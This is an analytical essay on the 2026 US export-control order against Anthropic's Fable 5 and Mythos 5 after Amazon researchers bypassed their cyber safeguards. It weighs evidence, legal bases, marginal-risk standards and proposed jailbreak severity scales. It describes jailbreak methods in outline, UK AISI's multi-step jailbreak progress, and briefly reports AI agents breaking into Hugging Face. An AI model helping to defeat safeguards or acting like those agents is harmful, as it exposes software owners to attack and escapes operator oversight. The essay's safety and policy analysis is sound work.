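On the Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about Fable 5 with senior officials, according to press reports collected in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon's researchers had gotten the model to give information about cyberattacks, which its safeguards should have blocked. In several later calls, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told him he was making a bad decision.

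At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one company, without public rulemaking. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States, including its own employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

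Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees, and let the company's own foreign staff use it again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) notes that his letter did not mention Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

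### A warning from an investor and supplier

Amazon reported Anthropic even though, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out, it is a major investor in the company and provides it with computing power. Amazon also sells access to Claude through its own cloud service. A shutdown of Fable 5 would cost Amazon money, which makes its warning more credible than the same warning from a competitor. But this reasoning holds only if Jassy expected a shutdown, and he may have expected nothing worse than a quick repair.

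Amazon also had reasons to speak up. It told Fortune that it serves many public sector customers and that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Such a company benefits from a reputation for frankness, and Amazon might have shared the blame if hackers had misused a model running on its cloud. It is also unclear who started the tests. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon was answering a request from officials rather than volunteering a warning. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that researchers at several other companies had also bypassed the safeguards, but it doesn't name them.

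Amazon's motives mattered very little to the technical finding, because Anthropic reviewed the technique and accepted that it worked. Its seriousness remained in dispute, and on that question Jassy's opinion matters much less than his researchers' results. He personally telephoned Bessent and other officials, according to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). An official who gets such a call from an interested company should ask for the test report and give it to someone who can repeat the test, ideally on rival models as well. The company's interests then affect only what it chose to test.

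Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

### Two accounts of the same Friday

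David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on social media on 13 June. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way round Fable 5's safeguards that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. According to Sacks, the administration then issued the order reluctantly, and the order had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute.

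Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the day before, describes a narrow bypass that had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. The company said that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass, and that the government had supplied only "verbal evidence". It argued that if regulators withdrew a model whenever someone found a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything.

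Neither side denies that the bypass worked, or that Fable 5 was still on sale when the letter arrived. They disagree about how dangerous the bypass was and how much time Anthropic had. A person familiar with the company told Fortune that it got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security. White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. Both accounts could be true, since the 90-minute ultimatum could have come after hours of calls. But Anthropic eventually solved the problem by training a new classifier, which takes longer than 90 minutes. If the deadline is accurate, the company could only withdraw the model, and Sacks was misleading when he said it could choose between fixing the model and withdrawing it.

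In Anthropic's statement, "verbal evidence" refers only to what the government had supplied. The company says in the same statement that it had reviewed a written report that it believed to be the basis of the order. So it could answer the technical claim, though it had to guess which claim that was. The statement mentions flaws that Fable 5 had identified, but no attack code. On 30 June Anthropic disclosed that in one case the model had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The omission matters because Mythos models have their clearest lead in exploitation, and because Anthropic, which had filed papers for a stock market listing only days before, had a strong reason to play down the episode.

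### How much of the claim the evidence supports

In general terms, Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards by presenting a search for security flaws as ordinary maintenance work.

Nobody seriously disputes the underlying model's capability. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The dispute is about the bypass, which supports the government's claim only if it gives access to that exceptional ability rather than an ordinary one.

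Anthropic says it released only routine defensive work. The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it calls the behaviour in Amazon's report a borderline case. However, its own explanation of the classifiers lists finding vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests and building a chain of exploits among the clearly harmful ones. Code that exploits a single flaw must fall somewhere between the two, so calling it "routine" is generous.

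UK AISI found something more worrying than Amazon did. On the day of the release Xander Davies, who leads its red team, wrote that within a few hours his colleagues had built a jailbreak that got the model to give harmful answers to single questions. After two more days of work, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task. Davies called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had reported the result in the document that accompanied the model, and it was still accurate to say on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. But a reader of that statement alone would not have known how close the British team had come. If American officials relied on this work, they had a better case than Amazon's report gave them, though Sacks cited only the trusted partner.

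The public evidence for the actor link comes from one anonymous source. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group of having gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this with the company. Nolan writes that the group used Amazon's jailbreak, but Albergotti writes that it is unclear how the group got in. If it got in through one of Anthropic's partners, the remedy was to vet or remove that partner, and a better filter on Fable 5 would have done nothing. Semafor's later report suggests this route, since it says the United States was worried about partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

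Lutnick made no argument about harm in his letter. Neither side has publicly reported an attack that used Amazon's technique, but this is weak evidence that the technique was harmless, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days.

### Anthropic's test of eight other models

Whether the order prevents attacks depends on what attackers could get elsewhere. During the shutdown, Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the report's single exploit demonstration reproduced it. Five were older or smaller Claude models, two were OpenAI models, and one was Kimi K2.7.

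The result for Kimi K2.7 is the most useful because its developer is Chinese. An American order could have removed the other seven models from the market too, but it could not have stopped Kimi's developer from supplying its model. If Kimi can write the same exploit, withholding Fable 5 does not keep that exploit from a foreign attacker.

The party that ran this comparison has an interest in the result, and it has not said how many attempts each model needed or how much help each received. Saying that a model "could" produce the exploit doesn't distinguish one that succeeds once in fifty attempts from one that succeeds every time. The missing information would be easy to get, because Amazon has the tasks and anyone can buy access to most of the models. About 100 security professionals made a similar point in an open letter calling for the controls to end. According to Kahn (2026) in Fortune,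 they wrote that several existing models, including Kimi, could review code for flaws in much the same way. Most of them had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is evidence about the other models but not about the bypass.

Even a perfect comparison on these tasks would show only that Amazon's researchers had not obtained anything special. They might have done so if they had asked. An official told Axios that no other model on the market posed the same risk because none had reached Mythos's level of capability. This argument is also about marginal risk, but it concerns what the underlying model can do, while Anthropic's comparison concerns what it produced on one occasion.

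A tester could have measured how serious the bypass was by choosing tasks that Mythos 5 can do and older models almost never can, such as writing exploits for the Firefox flaws in Anthropic's April experiment, and trying them on Fable 5 with Amazon's technique. If Fable 5 completed many of them, the bypass would be as serious as Sacks said. If it refused or failed, the technique would give access only to abilities that other models already offer. Anthropic says the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", which may mean that it ran such a test or only that Amazon's report showed no such capabilities.

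### The outside reviewer

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, is the only independent expert known to have read Amazon's report. Anthropic sent it to her privately and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She helped negotiate exemptions from international export controls for defensive security work, and she sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

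In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris reports that the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. They then needed several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether a repair works. Moussouris concludes that the researchers had the model do what defenders do every day, and that this should never have led to an export control.

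She is an advocate on the policy, having spent years opposing broad controls and signed the open letter. Anthropic also chose her. Her description of the experiment is more valuable, partly because some of it is awkward for each side. The planted flaws were new, which doesn't fit Anthropic's statement that the flaws were already known. The experiment also involved manual work, which makes "cyber weapon" sound exaggerated. The researchers had included an Opus model, so any official who read the report had at least the beginnings of a comparison with weaker models.

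She also predicted that nobody could fix the bypass without making the model worse for defenders. By Anthropic's own measurement, its new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so she was right that a fix would make the model worse. Whether it really fixes the bypass depends on how well it handles variations on the technique, for which Anthropic gives no figure.

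Kahn also cites Axios, whose unnamed source said that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her may have contributed to the order. If this is true, officials were influenced by something irrelevant to whether Fable 5 was dangerous. They could have avoided the question of her politics by having a government laboratory repeat the experiment.

### What CAISI found

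The Commerce Department has such a laboratory, CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". When members of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he answered that assessment was CAISI's job. The company and the department thus both cited CAISI to support opposite conclusions.

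CAISI does not appear to have commented publicly on these safeguards, and after the reported June order to stop publishing, it could hardly have corrected either party. Anthropic's sentence is therefore the restricted company's own account of what its examiner thought. Kessler's answer is even less informative, because he did not say what CAISI had concluded or whether Lutnick had seen its conclusions before signing the letter.

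Even if Anthropic's claim is accurate, it may be a weak argument against the order, because safeguards can be extraordinarily strong by industry standards and still have one serious flaw. CAISI may also have tested the original safeguards only after 12 June, in which case Lutnick could not have known the result. Two dated documents would resolve most of this uncertainty: whatever CAISI gave the department before the order, and its report on the repaired model.

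### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with both. The first, section 744.22 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets BIS require licences when an item may serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to foreign nationals of every country and did not say which military-intelligence use he had in mind. The second, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

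In a letter dated 18 June, two Republicans and two Democrats asked Lutnick whether he had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said that "is informed" letters do not need one. That answer may be right for the military intelligence rule, but it is less convincing if the order relied on the emerging technology provision.

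BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Those goods cross a border, but when somebody in Paris uses Anthropic's model, the model stays on a server, and it isn't obvious that Anthropic has exported anything. Lawyers have proposed three things that might count as the export.

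The order's legal basis was strongest for the model's weights, because they are the technology itself. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But ordinary users never receive the weights. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights would reach only Anthropic's own foreign employees, who might include the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. The order therefore did the least for security when applied to the weights.

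Export rules might also cover the model's answers, because the rules apply to information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thinks this theory is arguable. But to justify a ban on all use, the government would have to show that the filters were too weak to stop those particular answers, which brings the question back to Amazon's report. Lutnick's letter also named the models, not any kind of answer.

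The theory that access itself is an export is the broadest one and best fits the letter. But BIS has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not release a technology. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese companies do this. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. The House also seems to have doubted that existing law reached this far, because in January it passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

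These arguments make the order look legally weak for ordinary users, but no court has ruled on them. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order set aside, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that the government had gone beyond the 2018 Act. The government lifted the controls a week later, and *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped the case. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not bring new models to the government voluntarily. The department can keep making that threat without having had to defend its legal theory in court.

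### Acting first and examining later

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the strongest reason for acting before the facts are clear, which is that nobody can "un-export a capability once it has proliferated". Attack code obtained from Fable 5 on Saturday would still exist on Monday, whereas the government could switch the model back on. Lutnick also had grounds for alarm that did not depend on Amazon. Anthropic had refused to release an earlier Mythos model publicly because of its hacking ability, and the same kind of ability was now behind a filter that two sets of testers had partly defeated within days.

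Roughly, the argument is that a pause makes sense if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the bypass releases the dangerous ability, *H* is the harm the pause would prevent if it does, and *C* is the loss the pause causes. If *H* is two hundred times *C*, any chance above half a per cent is enough, so a regulator facing a possible disaster needs little evidence to justify a pause for the first weekend.

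The same inequality also limits the kind of order that is justified. *H* includes only the harm that this order would prevent, so it is smaller if attackers can use Kimi instead. Officials should revise *p* after the first day, because they can have the bypass tested on harder tasks within days. The argument supports an order that targets the danger and ends or continues depending on the test results.

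Lutnick's order was badly targeted. As written, it let any American keep using Fable 5, although the bypass would work just as well for an American criminal. It cut off everyone only because Anthropic could not check users' nationalities. If officials wanted a complete shutdown, they should have ordered one and defended it; otherwise, they caused one by accident. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners, who were using it to find flaws in their own software. The weakness in Fable 5's filter did not justify this, since these partners already had a version with fewer safeguards. The suspicion about China might have justified removing one partner.

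The order did considerable harm. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. In August five U.S. senators (2026) wrote to the administration that the unpredictability of such orders encourages customers to adopt Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the order. Share prices can rise for many reasons, but investors evidently did not think the order had hurt that laboratory.

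Officials could have imposed narrower restrictions on 12 June, as they did two weeks later when they limited Mythos 5 to named institutions and let Anthropic's foreign staff return to work. For Fable 5, they could have suspended public access for a few days while CAISI tested the bypass on harder tasks. Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers, so telling the company about the concern would not have caused the model to spread beyond those servers.

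The government also did damage by not giving its reasons for the order. Lutnick named no test result, review date or condition for lifting the controls. The next day, Sacks said on social media that the restriction should end once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. The letter of 26 June suggests that officials wanted more than a fix. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on future releases. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* adds that the company reportedly agreed to notify the government of malicious activity. These commitments may be sensible, but they do not make Amazon's bypass less dangerous. If a government obtains such commitments in exchange for lifting an emergency order, later companies have reason to suspect that it used the emergency partly as leverage.

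It also left people free to suspect that officials were punishing Anthropic over the Pentagon's contract terms. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by publicly celebrating the order. On 26 June, however, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, reportedly over similar fears about hacking, which is some evidence against the suspicion. OpenAI received a request before release, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties, but that could be because Anthropic had refused a request and not because officials held a grudge. Outsiders could have checked whether Lutnick was treating the two companies alike if he had written down what Fable 5 did in the test and what result from any company's model would bring the same order.

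## What evidence should count, and how much

The Pentagon's designation and the export order had larger consequences than most security claims about AI, but the published evidence for them was thinner. The table compares them with six other prominent claims from 2025 and 2026. Its second column uses the five links a security claim needs: capability, bypass, actor, harm and prevention.

| Who claimed what | Links with public evidence | Independent check | Who stood to gain | What became of it |
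|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI: their new models may help people make biological weapons (from May 2025) | Capability, mainly in planning | A laboratory trial with mid-2025 models, inconclusive | Both developers, by seeming careful and their models powerful | Still open; the developers strengthened their own safeguards |
| CAISI and the Commerce Secretary: DeepSeek's models are weak and insecure, and foreign AI is dangerous (September 2025) | Capability, bypass | Cisco and UK AISI, on parts of it | American AI companies | The measurements held up; the conclusion about foreign AI did not |
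| Anthropic: a Chinese state group, GTG-1002, spied with Claude's help (November 2025) | Bypass | Nobody in public | Anthropic, which sells AI for cyber defence | No public confirmation; Anthropic corrected one figure |
| The Pentagon: Anthropic might sabotage its own model (March 2026) | None for sabotage | Two courts | The Pentagon, in a contract dispute | One court overturned a designation; another upheld a second one under a different statute |
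| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview is too good at hacking for general release (April 2026) | Capability | UK AISI, Epoch AI and software maintainers | Anthropic, through publicity | Confirmed for exploiting flaws, uncertain for finding them |
| The Commerce Department: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are too dangerous for foreigners (June 2026) | Capability, bypass | One outside expert read Amazon's report; CAISI published nothing | Anthropic's rivals, and officials who obtained commitments from it | The department lifted the order after 18 days |
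| Hugging Face, then OpenAI: AI agents broke into Hugging Face (July 2026) | Capability, harm | The two companies' separate records; METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI, which cites the incident in its policy proposals | Confirmed; the agents' motive is in dispute |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra has critical cyber capability (September 2026) | Capability | Outside testers, with mixed results | OpenAI, through publicity | OpenAI released the model but restricted its full cyber functions |

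Almost every claimant had something to gain, so regulators can't use self-interest to tell good claims from bad ones. Even an embarrassing incident can be useful to the company responsible for it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for stronger security standards across the industry, although the agents involved were OpenAI's own.

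When outsiders checked a claim, the measurement usually held up better than the claimant's conclusion. Mythos Preview could exploit flaws, but the software's maintainers rated far fewer of its findings as serious than the model had. Amazon's bypass worked, but "cyber weapon" was an exaggeration on the published evidence. A reviewer should therefore judge the measurement and the conclusion separately.

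Most of the evidence the claimants published is about capability and bypass, and hardly any is about prevention. Anthropic came closest to providing evidence on prevention when it compared Mythos Preview with its own older model. After the export order, the only published test of whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere came from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted.

We cannot estimate from these eight cases how often security claims are true. They are well known because somebody important made the claim or somebody fought it, so a claim that an agency quietly dropped or that everybody accepted would not be on the list. Five of the eight involve Anthropic. Even a random sample of eight claims, five of them correct, would give a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 91% for the share of all claims that are correct.

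### Proof of marginal risk

One standard asks what difference the model makes. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed it for open models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist already.
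4. Present evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to say how much open models add to dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also explain that researchers studying the same danger disagreed because some covered only a few of the steps in assessing it, while others covered different steps with different assumptions. A researcher who stops at the second step might report that a model repeats what is already in a library, while one who starts at the fourth might report that it gives dangerous answers, and they could both be right.

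In its July 2024 report on open-weight models, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk these models add to what existing technology already allows. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time, but did not rule out future ones. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence, and prepare to act if the risks grew. Two years later, the department restricted Fable 5 without publishing anything on what foreign attackers could already do with Kimi K2.7, a comparison needed to assess marginal risk.

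This standard is attractive because it exposes restrictions that would achieve nothing and leaves defenders with tools that attackers have anyway. Anthropic applies a version of it to Fable 5, whose classifiers are meant to stop users from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. Anthropic treats searches for flaws that those models can find as low-risk.

How well the standard works depends on the baseline, and people do not agree on one. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body that also helped to fund the laboratory trial in biology, calls the choice an open question. A tester might compare a new model with a search engine, with last year's models, or with a rival released last week. Using the newest rival creates a loophole. Suppose a regulator permits any model that raises an amateur attacker's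 chance of success by no more than two percentage points over the best model on sale. After ten releases, the chance could be twenty points higher even though every model had passed. A second comparison, with what was available on a fixed date such as January 2025, would reveal the rise.

A comparison also goes out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that most evaluations still lack a systematic baseline, and that a baseline test at release cannot show how much harm an open model will do later. Users can, for example, train the model further and weaken its protections. The framework proposes agreeing in advance on which changes would trigger a new test. This is sensible for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but the developer of an open model cannot recall the weights after a bad result, although the result can still warn defenders.

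Finally, every developer can cite another model that is easier to misuse as a reason not to act. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attempts, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Anthropic could argue that restricting Fable 5 is pointless while the two weaker models are on the market. The makers of those models could say that tightening their safeguards is pointless while open models exist. If regulators accepted both arguments, no developer would have to do anything, which is the argument for a common rule. However, the test measured how easy the safeguards were to defeat, and a model with weak safeguards adds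 little danger if it is also less capable.

### Acting before the proof arrives

Demanding proof of marginal risk is a problem if nobody has to produce the evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. It points out that the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985 benefited from calls for more evidence, which delayed regulation. The paper argues that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence, and it proposes 15 regulatory goals for doing so.

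The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Models improve faster than researchers can gather evidence about their risks. A government that acts early may impose a useless or harmful rule, but waiting may leave people unprotected.

The historical examples are less convincing for AI than they first seem. We remember the warnings about tobacco and fossil fuels because they were right. A fair sample would include warnings that came to nothing, such as OpenAI's about GPT-2. AI developers also have different incentives. Tobacco companies denied a danger that outsiders had found, whereas AI developers often announce the danger themselves, so a regulator has to worry about exaggeration as well as concealment.

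Precaution doesn't settle which measure to take, because a restriction can be the more dangerous choice. Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, argues that the export order targeted the wrong problem, because the real one is underfunded software that Mythos could help repair. He is Mozilla's chief technology officer, and Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to fix its browser, so he has an interest in the outcome. He concedes that an export control can gain time.

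The disagreement with Kapoor and colleagues is narrower than it looks. Casper and colleagues want governments to make somebody look for the evidence, which should include the missing comparisons. The two groups still disagree about what to do in the meantime. The argument from Casper and colleagues strongly supports compulsory testing, but it gives much less support to a long ban on one model, particularly if the ban also stops outsiders from testing it.

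### Saying how likely and how sure

US intelligence analysts have dealt with uncertain warnings for much longer than AI regulators have. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, whose current version dates from 2015, requires them to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations, and say when and why a judgment has changed.

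The directive also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen, and the directive ties each expression to a range, such as 20 to 45% for "unlikely" and 55 to 80% for "likely". Confidence describes how good the basis for the judgment is. I might give a fair coin and a stranger's coin the same 50% chance of landing heads. My confidence would be high for the fair coin and low for the stranger's. Analysts must not state confidence and likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

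Few of the eight claims would meet the directive's standards. "Cannot rule out" expresses no likelihood, and Anthropic published no basis for its "high confidence" about GTG-1002. The official behind the Pentagon's memorandum would have had to consider the obvious alternative explanation for Anthropic's behaviour, that it wanted different contract terms. The claim about Fable 5 might have become: "This technique likely gives attackers help they could not get from another public model. Our confidence is low because only one company has tried it, on a small number of tasks."

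These rules take almost no effort to follow, and they are most useful for questions that no experiment can settle, such as whether a hostile state will try to steal a model. An agency can still publish its estimate of the likelihood and its level of confidence without revealing its sources, and critics can compare a series of such estimates with what happens.

A well-written judgment can still be wrong. The US intelligence estimate of October 2002 expressed "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, but investigators later found that it had no active programmes. The reforms that produced the directive followed that failure. An analyst can also list a weak alternative only to dismiss it. The directive binds intelligence agencies, so the Commerce Secretary and developers don't have to follow it, though a regulator could ask them to.

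### A scale for jailbreaks

During the dispute over Fable 5, the two sides had no shared way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Outside testers had the same difficulty. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* draws on Gleave's experience leading FAR.AI, and says that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but then dispute their severity and decide alone when to fix them.

At the end of June Anthropic proposed a common scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic published an early draft shortly afterwards. The draft covers only hacking and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

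- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other models. The score falls if much of the output is wrong and only an expert could pick out the useful parts.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on one flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
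- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that a trusted tester keeps secret scores zero.

The reviewer adds up the scores to get a provisional level. The reviewer may raise this level but not lower it, for example raising it if the model has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the reviewer stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

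Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that led a model to it then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the baseline has risen and the same jailbreak would score zero.

By Anthropic's account of June, Amazon's technique would probably also rate CJS-0, since weaker models could produce everything in the report. Anthropic, whose product was under restriction, thus helped write a scale that may give no weight to the reason for the restriction. That is a reason to let others control the scale, but it doesn't make the rule wrong, because the rule just applies marginal risk to a jailbreak. The scale also makes the dispute with the government easier to settle, because the two sides mainly disagreed about capability gain,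 which a laboratory can measure.

Adding up the scores is more questionable. A technique that scores 4 for capability gain and zero on the other three criteria has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four, although the first gives expert-level help and the second is a mild nuisance. Anthropic relies on reviewers to notice this and raise the level. A discoverability score can also become outdated within hours if somebody posts the technique online.

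Four days before Anthropic announced its criteria, CNAS suggested a different set: universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the released material is) and diffusion (how many people can get or repeat the technique). Depth, which has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for a single answer from one that works through a long conversation or while the model carries out a task by itself. UK AISI's testers had progressed from the first kind toward the second with Fable 5. CNAS also wants the response to increase with severity, from a repair to identity checks on users to cutting off public access.

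Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS gave people a common language, but many organisations used the scores to decide what to repair first. The article cites research in which this worked no better than choosing at random, because the score doesn't reflect whether anyone is attacking the flaw or what the affected computer does. Likewise, a jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. The article argues that a body independent of the developers should own the scale, and favours a project of the security organisation OWASP, of which its writer is a founding member.

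For now, developers still control how jailbreaks are scored. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released Version 1.0 of a framework for cyber jailbreaks. Kumari's *Explained* lists its factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, which closely follow Anthropic's four. The Forum calls it an initial release, plans to try it on different jailbreaks, and is accepting comments until 21 December. A regulator can already ask for the four scores and the tests behind them, but writing a particular total into law as the trigger for a ban would be premature.

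A severity score covers the bypass link and part of marginal risk, but it doesn't estimate whether anyone will carry out an attack or whether a restriction would stop them.

### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how the strength of the evidence should limit what a regulator does. The numbers are invented.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models give attackers a serious new ability. People make security claims against 80% of those models and, because of honest mistakes and self-interest, against 30% of the other 900. That produces 80 true claims and 270 false ones. A regulator who knows only that someone has made a claim should therefore put the chance that it is true at 80 in 350, or about 23%.

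An independent laboratory now tests all 350 models. Its test detects 80% of the dangerous ones and raises a false alarm for 10% of the rest, so 64 dangerous models and 27 others test positive. A model that tests positive therefore has a 64 in 91 chance of being dangerous, or about 70%. In Directive 203's terms, a positive result moves the claim that a model is dangerous from "unlikely" to "likely".

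What a regulator may do about a security claim depends on the harm of ignoring the claim if it is true and of acting on it if it is false. Let *L* be the loss that a restriction averts if the claim is true, *C* the loss it causes if the claim is false, and *p* the chance that the claim is true. Restricting the model is better than doing nothing when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently, when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*).

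| Measure | Cost if the claim is false | Loss averted if it is true | Justified above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short pause | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Permanent withdrawal | 20 | 9 | 69% |
| Short pause that averts only a third of the loss | 1 | 3 | 25% |

With a loss of 9, the 23% probability based on the bare claim is high enough to justify a short pause but far too low to justify permanent withdrawal. The 70% probability after a positive test is just high enough for withdrawal. An official can therefore honestly call a danger unlikely and still be right to pause the model. Officials who believe they must sound certain before they can act have a reason to exaggerate, but this calculation doesn't require certainty.

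The 9 must already exclude whatever legitimate users lose when the claim is true. If they lose as much when the claim is true as when it is false, and nobody has subtracted that loss, the pause is worthwhile only if the claim has more than about an 11% chance of being true. The withdrawal is never worthwhile, because it causes a loss of 20 to prevent a loss of 9.

The first two rows also assume that both measures avert the same loss. In that case, nobody should ever choose the withdrawal, because the pause would avert that loss at a twentieth of the cost. A withdrawal makes sense only if it prevents something that a pause doesn't, such as an attack by somebody who waits for the pause to end. If the pause averts a loss of only 3, as in the third row, the bare claim at 23% narrowly fails to justify the pause. After the positive test, both measures are better than doing nothing, but the pause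 has an expected benefit of about 1.8 and the withdrawal less than 0.5. The withdrawal becomes the better choice only above 76%. Passing the 69% threshold was therefore not enough, because the regulator also had to compare the withdrawal with the pause.

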